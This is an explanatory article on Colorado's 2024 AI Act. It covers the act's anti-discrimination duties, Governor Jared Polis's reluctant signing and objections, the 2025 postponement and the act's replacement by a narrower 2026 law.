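# Jared Polis and the signing, delay and revision of the Colorado AI Act

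## What the 2024 law required and how Polis came to sign it

Jared Polis, a Democrat who was an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s before he entered politics, has been governor of Colorado since January 2019. Term limits require him to leave office in January 2027. On 17 May 2024 he reluctantly signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, the first broad US state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. The same day, he sent the legislature a letter setting out his reservations. Polis, the legislature and the industry argued over the act's text for the next two years. No company ever had to comply with it, because lawmakers first postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026.

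Whether Colorado's law was the first of its kind depends on how one counts. Utah had enacted a consumer protection law on AI in March 2024, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Colorado's law went much further, mainly because it imposed a general duty of care on the companies that make and use AI.

### What the act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* dealt with "high-risk" AI systems, which it defined as those that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on what terms, in any of eight fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The threshold for a substantial factor was low, because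 the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. A score that a person read before deciding was enough.

A developer is a company that builds an AI system, or deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer is an employer, lender, landlord or other body that uses a high-risk system.

The act defines "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected trait. These traits include age, race, sex, disability, religion and limited proficiency in English. Because the definition covers "impact", a tool that screens out far more women than men could qualify even if nobody meant it to. But the word "unlawful" seems to limit the definition to differences that other law already forbids. The National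 Association of Attorneys General leaves that word out of its paraphrase, which makes the act look broader than its text.

The act excludes many everyday technologies from the high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. That is already the act's test for a high-risk system, so the list mainly offers reassurance. The exclusion for systems that "perform a narrow procedural task" has no such condition and therefore exempts more, although the act doesn't define the phrase.

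### The duties

The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Under that wording, a company whose system produced a discriminatory result had not breached this duty if it had used reasonable care. A company that carried out the act's specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

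For developers, the specific duties were mostly about paperwork that travels with the product. They had to give deployers:

- a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones;
- a high-level summary of the type of training data;
- an account of the system's limitations and of how the developer had tested it for discrimination;
- whatever else the deployer needed for its own assessment.

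A developer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system already in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

The act required more of deployers. Each needed a risk-management programme, measured against recognised standards such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Each also had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Deployers had to conduct a separate annual review to check that the system was not discriminating, and report any discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

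The law also entitled the person affected to notice before the decision and, if the decision was adverse, to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and a chance to appeal. Any AI system meant to interact with consumers, high-risk or not, had to come with a disclosure that it was AI, unless that was obvious.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys a tool that scores résumés, and its recruiters interview only people who score above 70 out of 100. The score can change who gets the job, so the tool is high-risk under the law even though a recruiter sends the rejection. The vendor is the developer, and the company is the deployer.

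Before the employer starts using the tool, the vendor gives it documentation, including how the tool was tested for bias. The employer sets up a risk-management programme, completes an impact assessment and posts a statement on its website about the systems it uses. When an applicant sends in her résumé, the employer has to tell her, before deciding, that an AI system will play a substantial part in the decision, what the system is for and whom she can contact.

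She scores 58 and the employer turns her down. The employer must then tell her the principal reasons, including how much and in what way the score contributed, what type of data the tool processed and where the data came from. If the software misread a date and recorded a three-year gap in her employment, she can correct the date and appeal, and a human must review the appeal if that is technically feasible.

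She cannot learn from any of this whether the tool discriminates, so she depends on the employer's annual review. If the review shows that the tool unlawfully marks down applicants over 50, the employer has 90 days to notify the attorney general. If the employer also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor has 90 days to notify the attorney general and its other known customers for the tool. The applicant cannot sue under the act, but she can still bring a claim under existing employment law, where the act's presumption of reasonable care does not help the employer.

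### Exemptions and enforcement

If the same company had 30 employees instead of 200, it might have been exempt from some of these duties. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent staff could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement. To qualify, it had to avoid training the system on its own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and make available to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The law firm Mayer Brown told clients in *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) that such deployers were exempt from most of the requirements. That overstates the exemption, because the rejected applicant would still be entitled to notice, an explanation and an appeal.

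Other exemptions were based on existing regulation. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on their use of algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks and credit unions whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. The act did not cover systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, or certain health-care recommendations that a provider must act to implement. Its disclosure rules did not require anyone to reveal a trade secret, but a deployer that withheld information for that reason had to tell the consumer and explain the basis for withholding it.

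Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A violation was an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation according to the National Association of Attorneys General, a figure set by Colorado's general consumer protection statute. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

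### How the bill reached the governor

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces the idea to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a business news site.

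The plan for Colorado and Connecticut to pass paired bills failed when Ned Lamont, Connecticut's Democratic governor, threatened a veto. The Connecticut bill had passed the state's Senate but fell short in its House, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Rodriguez could kill his bill or have Colorado go first and alone. The Polis administration was among those who wanted him to turn it into a task force instead, but he went ahead with the bill. The state attorney general's office, which would have to enforce the law, had the opposite concern from the governor's and testified that the bill contained too few guardrails, The Sum & Substance reported.

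Rodriguez did agree to narrow the bill's scope. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the original version required developers of general-purpose models, among other duties, to have a copyright policy and a detailed summary of training content. It also required machine-readable marking of synthetic images and text, and let district attorneys enforce the law alongside the attorney general. These requirements and the district attorneys' role were removed before the final vote. Not every change favoured business. The original bill would have given violators 60 days to fix a problem during the first year of enforcement, but the final act had no such grace period. An amendment also added the right to appeal, which became one of the industry's main grievances.

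The Senate first passed the bill by 23-11 on 3 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House passed an amended version by 41-22 on 8 May, the last scheduled day of the session, and the Senate approved that version by 28-7 the same day. News reports gave the House vote and this second Senate vote. The House split was largely partisan, with 39 Democrats and two Republicans in favour and six Democrats and 16 Republicans against (LegiScan, *Roll Call*, 2024).

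### The calls for a veto

On 7 May, while the bill was still in the legislature, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto it if it passed. Its letter argued that lawmakers had rushed the bill without first identifying gaps in existing law, and that small businesses would face new litigation and compliance costs. The complaint about haste had some merit, because the bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks and through the House in five days. The warning about litigation was weaker, because the act created no right for individuals to sue.

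Three days later the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, also urged a veto. It preferred to strengthen Colorado's existing civil rights laws, which apply whether or not a computer is involved, and it pointed out that the source of a biased outcome can be hard to trace. It claimed that the bill would force companies to reveal essential business intelligence and post details of their training data online. This overstated the bill's requirements, because developers had to give deployers only high-level summaries of training data, and the bill protected trade secrets. Deployers did, however, have to describe "in detail" on their websites the information they collected and used.

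The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to Polis the day before he signed the act. In the letter, obtained by The Colorado Sun (2024), the association called the process "rushed" and said the definition of AI was broad enough to cover all software. Its stronger argument was that, because rejected consumers have no way of knowing whether an algorithm discriminated, they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". As written, the act did let consumers appeal every adverse consequential decision arising from a high-risk system, without having to allege discrimination. That may not be a defect, since an applicant whose résumé the software misread also has a fair grievance.

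Industry was not of one mind. Workday, which sells human-resources software, congratulated Polis on the law while agreeing that it had room for improvement.

Consumer advocates thought the bill was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement provisions were very weak, its small-business exemption was "way too broad" and its trade-secret exemption was open to abuse. He still thought the bill was about as good as he could have hoped for, given that by his account it derived from model legislation by a human-resources technology company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and elsewhere, but not in Colorado. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, also backed signing the bill and wanted the legislature to strengthen it afterwards. Both camps expected the text to change before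 it took effect, but they wanted opposite changes.

### Why Polis signed

People at the Capitol speculated that Polis would veto the bill. Earlier in May, he had told reporters that he felt comfortable with it because it would not take effect until 1 February 2026, which would "leave ample time for any improvements", The Colorado Sun reported. The bill reached his desk on 13 May and he signed it four days later.

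Colorado's legislature normally sits only from January to May, so the twenty months between the signing and the act's planned effective date included just one full regular session. Signing also meant that the act would come into force as written unless its critics assembled a majority to amend it, whereas a veto would have required Rodriguez to start again in 2025.

Polis's signing letter shows that he was counting on Congress as well as the legislature. Besides raising worries about innovation and the act's complexity, he asked for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes his request that Washington "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". Richards (2024), who had signed the U.S. Chamber's request for a veto, wrote that the letter "sounded more like a veto".

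Business groups took the letter as an invitation to respond. A week after the signing, a coalition of them thanked Polis for his concerns but told him that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024).

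## Polis's objections to the law he signed

In his signing letter, Polis called for federal rules and made three complaints about the law. The weakest was that it covered unintentional discrimination. He also complained that it burdened companies with paperwork and might hurt a growing industry.

### Results "regardless of intent"

Polis wrote that laws against discrimination "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct", as quoted in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. SB 24-205 instead regulated results "regardless of intent", and he encouraged legislators to reexamine that approach before the law took effect.

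Employment law had made the same departure from requiring intent in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company, a North Carolina electric utility, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. Black workers met these requirements far less often than white workers, and the company could not show that either requirement predicted job performance. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers. It read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to forbid practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, and in 2015 the Court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers unintended discriminatory effects.

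Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, and the usual first check for it compares selection rates. Suppose a screening tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's selection rate is 0.6 of the men's. Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 40 women to reach 0.8. This is only a rule of thumb, because selecting 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women also gives a ratio of 0.6, but a gap in such small groups could easily be due to chance. Even if the ratio is low, the employer can still win by showing that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the applicant can point to a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

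The EEOC is close to withdrawing those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the prohibition is in the statute, which does not exempt software, and SHRM, the human-resources association, still tells employers to check their policies for unintended discriminatory outcomes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues that the disparate-impact provisions protect workers from unfair barriers that AI creates.

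Polis did write "generally", and some discrimination law does require proof of intent, chiefly the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* supports him, claiming that plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases must prove intentional conduct. That may be true, but it doesn't mean the law permits unintentional discrimination. Polis's premise was wrong for hiring and housing, two of the main fields that SB 24-205 covered.

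His description of SB 24-205 was also only half right. The law did appear to cover unintended effects, but as Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) pointed out in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum brief, it required only reasonable care, which probably falls short of strict liability. Labour, consumer and civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, objected to this standard in their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They argued that existing law prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care, and that the new duty signalled "a laxer standard" for machines.

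An intent test would also work poorly for software. It would catch a case like Citigroup's, which Colorado attorney general Phil Weiser described in a September 2024 speech, *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*. By his account, the bank used software that intentionally denied credit to Armenian Americans. But the test would miss a résumé scorer that learned from a mostly male workforce to mark women down when neither the vendor nor the employer wanted that. Industry's own redraft of the definition would still have covered disparate impact in hiring. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, defines algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that violates state or federal anti-discrimination law, which includes Title VII and its disparate impact rule.

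### The "complex compliance regime"

Polis had a stronger case against what the law required before any harm occurred. Under Title VII, an employer must answer for a discriminatory result once someone challenges it. SB 24-205 required employers to check for such results every year and report any they found, even if nobody had complained. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI company, asked Colorado Newsline whether the state was moving "from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens".

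Weiser made the fullest case for Polis's side in that speech. He said that reviewing conduct after the fact is the more common way to guard against discrimination, and that the state should not add disclosure duties if existing safeguards are enough that the duties would bring consumers more costs than benefits. This is a better argument than the one about intent, because one can accept everything in *Griggs* and still doubt that annual paperwork is the way to enforce it.

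After-the-fact enforcement, however, depends on somebody noticing the harm. The *Coalition Letter* groups argued that people often don't know which companies use automated systems, and that companies have good reasons to keep quiet about it. They pointed to New York City's ordinance on AI hiring tools, which applies only where the tool effectively replaces or dominates human judgment. Employers could decide for themselves whether they were covered, and the groups said almost all of them ignored the ordinance. One of Weiser's own examples also counts against waiting, because no later investigation could undo the harm. Dutch tax authorities used a flawed algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and the state took more than a thousand children into foster care.

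Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* also quotes Polis's complaint that the law had only "narrow exceptions for small deployers". This is doubtful for deployers, because the main exemption covered those with fewer than 50 employees, whereas Title VII applies to private employers with 15 or more, as the National Law Review notes. The complaint is fair for developers, because the law gave small ones no comparable exemption, so a three-person start-up selling a hiring tool had the same duties as Workday. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* reports that Eli Wood, founder of the software firm Black Flag Design, feared that companies like his would be held responsible for bias in open-source models that others had built.

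### What compliance would have cost

Businesses offered few numbers in 2024. Sixteen industry groups told Polis a week after the signing that the law created "unacceptable risk" for companies thinking of investing in Colorado, but their *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) contains no cost figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that nearly a quarter of small businesses already used AI and 39% expected to use it within a year, but most of those uses would not involve deciding who gets a job or a loan.

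The state's own budget estimates depended on how each office read the law's definitions. Colorado's Judicial Department asked for $673,957 and 7.6 full-time positions for the first year, mostly in probation services, because it assumed that the law covered any work a computer did without a human. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's nonpartisan analysts, read the definition of AI more narrowly and decided that no new appropriation was necessary (*Final Fiscal Note*, 2024). They also thought agencies had time to ask for money later. A small company could misjudge the law's scope as badly as the Judicial Department did.

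The most useful figures per company come from California, which commissioned an official estimate for its own rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an American Enterprise Institute article, sets out the method:

| Task in the first year | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 120 | $56.40 | $6,768 |
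| Automated-decision rules | 240 to 360 | $91.14 | $21,874 to $32,810 |

Together, these costs come to about $29,000 to $40,000 in the first year, and the California economists expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. The first-year cost would be roughly $140 to $200 per employee for the 200-person Denver employer in the earlier example. For a firm of 60, just above Colorado's exemption, it would be about $480 to $660 per employee, because the estimate doesn't depend on company size. The burden would therefore have been tolerable for most mid-sized employers but heavier for those just above the exemption.

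These numbers apply only loosely to Colorado. California's rules include a right to opt out of automated decisions, and the economists who estimated the programmers' hours relied largely on their own judgment. Rinehart regards the totals as a lower bound for laws such as Colorado's, partly because small firms would hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760. He also had three chatbots estimate the hours for that assessment, but their answers ranged from 90 to 580 and are weak evidence of what any real company would spend. The Reason Foundation later reported his figure as "around $20,000 per company", close to the low end for the automated-decision rules alone.

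Colorado's law also had features that would have held costs down. Rice and her colleagues noted that one impact assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, that an assessment written for another law could count if it was similar enough, and that deployers could choose their own tests for bias. Letting deployers choose would have saved them money, but civil society groups feared that companies would pick tests they were sure to pass.

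### Harm to a growing industry

Polis wrote that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on an industry behind important technological advances. Nobody could check this prediction because the law never took effect. The figures opponents later used to support it come mainly from an August 2025 report by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a pro-business research group.

Its largest estimate, about 40,000 jobs lost in 2030, is based on the assumption that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors, including health care and finance. The institute chose 1% itself, in part because it had little data, and then ran the figure through a standard model of the state economy. The model estimated the effect of a 1% cost increase, so its result is not evidence that SB 24-205 would have caused one. When the institute instead assumed a 10% rise in employers' spending on human-resources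 technology, it estimated 1,480 fewer jobs.

The institute took more steps to reach the other widely quoted estimate, a loss of 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in output by 2030. It started with a 2018 study of venture capital in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The study found that weekly deals fell 17% and the money raised per deal fell 39.6%. The institute expected $292 million of new venture investment in Colorado in 2026, so it calculated that a 17% drop would mean a loss of about $50 million. Using the same method through 2030, it estimated 328 fewer jobs. With a 39.6% drop, the estimate was 764 fewer jobs, which the institute called "a more likely scenario".

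The institute then cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by 40%, which raised its estimate of job losses fortyfold. Nothing in the European study supports that step. The study found a fall in the average venture deal, not in the output of an entire sector, and the GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, not only to those that automate major decisions about people. The institute also left most effects on consumers out of its analysis, so it counted any benefit from less discrimination as zero.

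The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) repeats the $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs figures without these caveats, as "one estimate", and adds that the law's passage helped start an exodus of technology companies. Companies may well have avoided Colorado because of a law that was not yet in force. But in an employer survey described by the Rocky Mountain Voice, a local news outlet, businesses most often named rules on labour and employment (41%) and the environment (32%) as their top concern. Polis's worry was most plausible for small developers who needed investors, and much less so for the state economy as a whole.

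### The joint letter of June 2024

Some 200 business leaders wrote to Polis about their "collective concern" over the law, Colorado Politics reported. On 13 June 2024, less than four weeks after the signing, he published a letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space" together with Weiser and Rodriguez, the law's own sponsor. They promised to work on five changes before the law took effect:

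- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the riskiest ones;
- regulating mainly the developers of those systems, not smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy;
- replacing proactive disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- making the consumer's right of appeal a right to take a suspected case of discrimination to the attorney general;
- considering other ways to welcome innovation, especially for early-stage companies.

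The listed changes do not address intent, the subject of Polis's most specific legal objection. They mostly answered his complaint about compliance, and they would have altered the law a great deal. Under the June plan, the rejected applicant whose employment dates the software misread might never learn that a tool had scored her, and she could no longer appeal to the employer. The attorney general would have no discrimination to investigate, because a misread date is only a mistake.

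The plan to concentrate on developers had two problems. Industry groups had argued, as Rice and her colleagues recorded, that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers, and employers are the ones who see which applicants get interviews. The plan also put the burden on the companies whose growth Polis wanted to protect. The promise to early-stage firms could offset that burden, but it was the vaguest of the five. Weiser made it more definite in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), where he proposed exempting start-ups from assessment duties if they had raised no more than $10 million, earned no more than $5 million and existed for five years or less.

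Rodriguez gave up the most. He had told colleagues that "at the base of this bill" were "accountability, assessments, and disclosures", but he now agreed to move away from proactive disclosure and to send appeals to the attorney general instead of the company. He had also warned that every year of delay would make the technology harder to regulate, yet the letter left open the possibility of postponing the law. In return, he had Polis's commitment to revise the law rather than repeal it. But Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, responded that it looked forward to working with policymakers on "repealing SB 205".

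The letter stated intentions but was not binding, and Weiser sounded less sure by September, when he called the choice between proactive duties and later review "a critical question". Labour and consumer groups that supported the law had not signed the letter. They wrote in the *Coalition Letter* that many of the provisions industry wanted to remove were already compromises, and that if lawmakers reopened them, the groups would push for a stricter law, including a right for consumers to sue.

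## How the law was delayed and then replaced

Rodriguez introduced the promised revision, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, about ten days before the legislative session ended. Technology companies and venture capitalists attacked it immediately, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado's lingering AI law* (2025). On 5 May Weiser told a Senate committee that the bill was "inadequate". He suggested that deployers might only have to disclose that they used AI in major decisions, with any impact assessments left to developers. He also warned that his department would struggle to police so many deployers. If lawmakers couldn't fix the bill before the session ended, he wanted them to delay the 2024 act for a year.

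The same day, Weiser, Polis, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress sent a letter asking for a delay until January 2027. They got neither a fix nor a delay that spring. Coltrain and Klamann report in the Denver Post article *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that Rodriguez killed his own bill when it became clear that others would change it in ways he didn't like. Representative Brianna Titone, a lead sponsor of the 2024 act, then filibustered a last-minute attempt to postpone it and stopped the attempt, Simon (2025) writes in *Colorado's AI Act*.

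### The special session of August 2025

On 6 August 2025, Polis called a special session of the legislature, which the state constitution limits to the subjects in the governor's call. His executive order, *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* (2025), dealt mainly with the budget. A federal tax law signed in July had cut the state's revenue, and his budget office projected a deficit of $783 million for the fiscal year. AI was the last of the order's four headings, after taxes, health care and food aid. The order allowed lawmakers to consider "adjustments and reductions" to the 2024 act's effects on businesses and governments.

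Polis tied the act to the deficit by saying it would cost state agencies nearly $5 million a year, about 0.6% of the shortfall. The order doesn't break that figure down, and in 2024 the legislature's analysts had seen no immediate need for new money. The deficit therefore gave Polis an opportunity to reopen the act but only a weak reason to do so. But even a short delay would help that year's budget, because Colorado's fiscal year ends on 30 June.

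Lawmakers introduced four competing bills. One would have repealed the act and relied on anti-discrimination language that applied to any technology, and another would have limited the act to employment and public safety. Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, was a 13-page rewrite centred on disclosure. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence it, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites.

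The bill failed over who should pay when an AI tool discriminates. It made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so anyone owed money could collect all of it from either company. If a court ordered payment of $100,000 and found the developer 20% to blame, the developer might have to pay the full amount and then try to recover $80,000 from the employer that used the tool.

As concessions, Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that deployers list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision, and had offered a three-month delay. On the evening of Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. But by Simon's account Rodriguez also removed the bill's safe harbours, which set out when a company could escape the shared liability. The deal collapsed on Monday morning. Rodriguez then withdrew the liability provision,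 but too late to save the deal.

Rodriguez and Titone both blamed the largest technology companies. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) quotes Rodriguez telling the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators "came together", but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't ...". Titone overstated the point when she said, in a speech quoted by The Colorado Sun (2025), that these companies "do not want any liability". The companies rejected a form of liability that Rodriguez had just made harsher, and seven months later the state's main technology trade group voted for a plan that made developers liable for their own share of the fault.

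Rodriguez cut his bill down to one change, which moved the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Titone took her name off the bill and urged colleagues to vote no. It passed the House by 48-14 and the Senate by 29-3 on 26 August, with Democrats casting 15 of the 17 votes against it. Polis signed it two days later.

Simon saw the outcome as a defeat for the industry because every duty in the act had survived, and he predicted that the new deadline would make wholesale changes "practically impossible". He was wrong. The new date fell after the 2026 regular session, which gave the act's critics four more months of lawmaking to replace it.

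### A work group without politicians

A 26-member task force, including four lawmakers and several lobbyists, spent the second half of 2024 on the act and reported more disagreement than agreement. On 13 October 2025, Polis convened a new group by letter, this time leaving out lawmakers and lobbyists and bringing in a professional facilitator. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said she had suggested this change a year earlier. The Gazette counted 19 voting members and two without a vote, while The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) counted 18. The members came from companies that develop AI, organisations that use it, and labour and advocacy groups. Furman and four others had sat on the earlier task force.

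The group met in private for five months, and its business members often opposed those from civil rights and labour organisations. On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that it had reached "unanimous agreement" on a replacement for the act. Coltrain and Klamann report that everyone voted for the framework, but nearly all did so with "targeted revisions", meaning that they still wanted amendments. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist in the group, was one of the few who accepted it without revisions. As late as the night before, Furman had suggested another postponement.

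The members agreed to divide liability by relative fault, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). In the $100,000 case, the vendor would owe $20,000 and the employer $80,000. A vendor would owe nothing if the employer had used the tool in a way the vendor never intended, marketed or agreed to. This removed the developers' fear of paying for their customers' mistakes. It also moved a risk onto the person who suffered the discrimination, who may be unable to recover the employer's $80,000 if the employer has gone out of business.

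### Twelve days in the legislature

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the framework as SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026. The bill cleared the legislature on 12 May, by 57-6 in the House and 34-1 in the Senate, according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Business groups had called the 2024 bill, which took four weeks to pass, rushed. The new bill passed in less than two weeks, although its main supporters had already spent six months negotiating its contents.

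Lawmakers made some changes to the March draft. The draft gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026), and the final law gives them 60. The draft also did not regulate contracts between developers and deployers. The final law voids any clause that shifts one company's liability for its own part in discrimination to the other, so a large vendor can't use its bargaining power to make a small employer take on all the risk.

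Polis signed the bill on 14 May, the day after the session closed. His spokesperson called it "a nation-leading model", according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

Some news pages missed the change. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) wrongly reported that enforcement was 22 days away. The new law may have added to the confusion, because it repeals the 2024 act on 1 January 2027 without changing that act's start date of 30 June. Read literally, this left the old act in effect for the second half of 2026. But only the attorney general could enforce that act, and on 27 April a federal magistrate judge had barred the state from doing so, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) accordingly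 describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

### The rejected applicant under the new law

The 2026 law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output used in decisions about people. It applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome.

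Mayer Brown says this test covers less than the old one, whereas Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says it probably covers more. Mayer Brown has the better reading, because under the 2024 act a score only had to be capable of changing the result.

The Denver employer that interviews only applicants who score above 70 is covered under either test. Its vendor must still describe the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and must now add instructions for human review. The vendor no longer has to explain how it tested the tool for discrimination. The employer can give notice through a prominent link near the application form. It needs no risk programme, impact assessment or annual review. It also doesn't have to tell the attorney general if it finds discrimination.

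If the applicant scores 58 and the employer rejects her, the employer has 30 days to send her a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The 2024 act would have entitled her to the principal reasons for the rejection, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) points out, but the new law doesn't mention reasons.

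She can still correct the date that the software misread, but she can't demand a correction of the score. She can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 act required one if technically feasible. An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could more easily refuse under the new wording, because reviewing them all is feasible but expensive. If she gets a review, the new law sets higher standards for it. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

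Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian who applied for scientific-writing jobs at 60, told senators that she couldn't get an interview. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience. She said the bill was "not ideal" but that the right to ask for a human review "would have made a difference" in her case, according to TSS Colorado's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026).

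The biggest loss for job applicants is that the 2026 law doesn't require anyone to check hiring tools for patterns of discrimination. The 2024 act would have required employers to do a yearly review, which could have revealed that a tool was unlawfully marking down people over 50. Under the 2026 law, an applicant has to suspect this herself and either sue under existing anti-discrimination law or persuade the attorney general to investigate.

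The new law has no exemption for small deployers. This matters less to a company of 30 people than it might seem, because the law also drops most of the duties the old exemption covered, for deployers of every size.

The new law ended the exemption for banks but removed legal services from the list of covered fields. Goodwin also counts health care among the fields where exemptions shrank, but this appears to conflict with the law's text. The 2024 act exempted only certain recommendations that a health-care provider had to act on. The new law exempts most organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law from nearly all its duties, except in employment decisions, and requires them to give patients little more than a general notice.

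### The five promises of June 2024

In the joint letter that the State of Colorado (2024) published four weeks after the first signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had named five changes to work on. The 2026 law contains none of them in full:

| Promised change | Result | What the 2026 law does |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems | Partly enacted | Defines the technology broadly, but covers it only where its output affects a consequential decision, and adds exclusions |
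| Regulate mainly developers | Not enacted | Leaves notices, explanations and human review to deployers, including small ones |
| Replace proactive disclosure with later investigation | Partly enacted | Ends impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, but keeps notice to consumers before a decision |
| Turn the right of appeal into a complaint to the attorney general | Not enacted | Keeps the appeal to the deployer, where commercially reasonable |
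| Consider other help for innovators, especially early-stage companies | Partly enacted | Gives all companies 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030, but has no exemption for start-ups |

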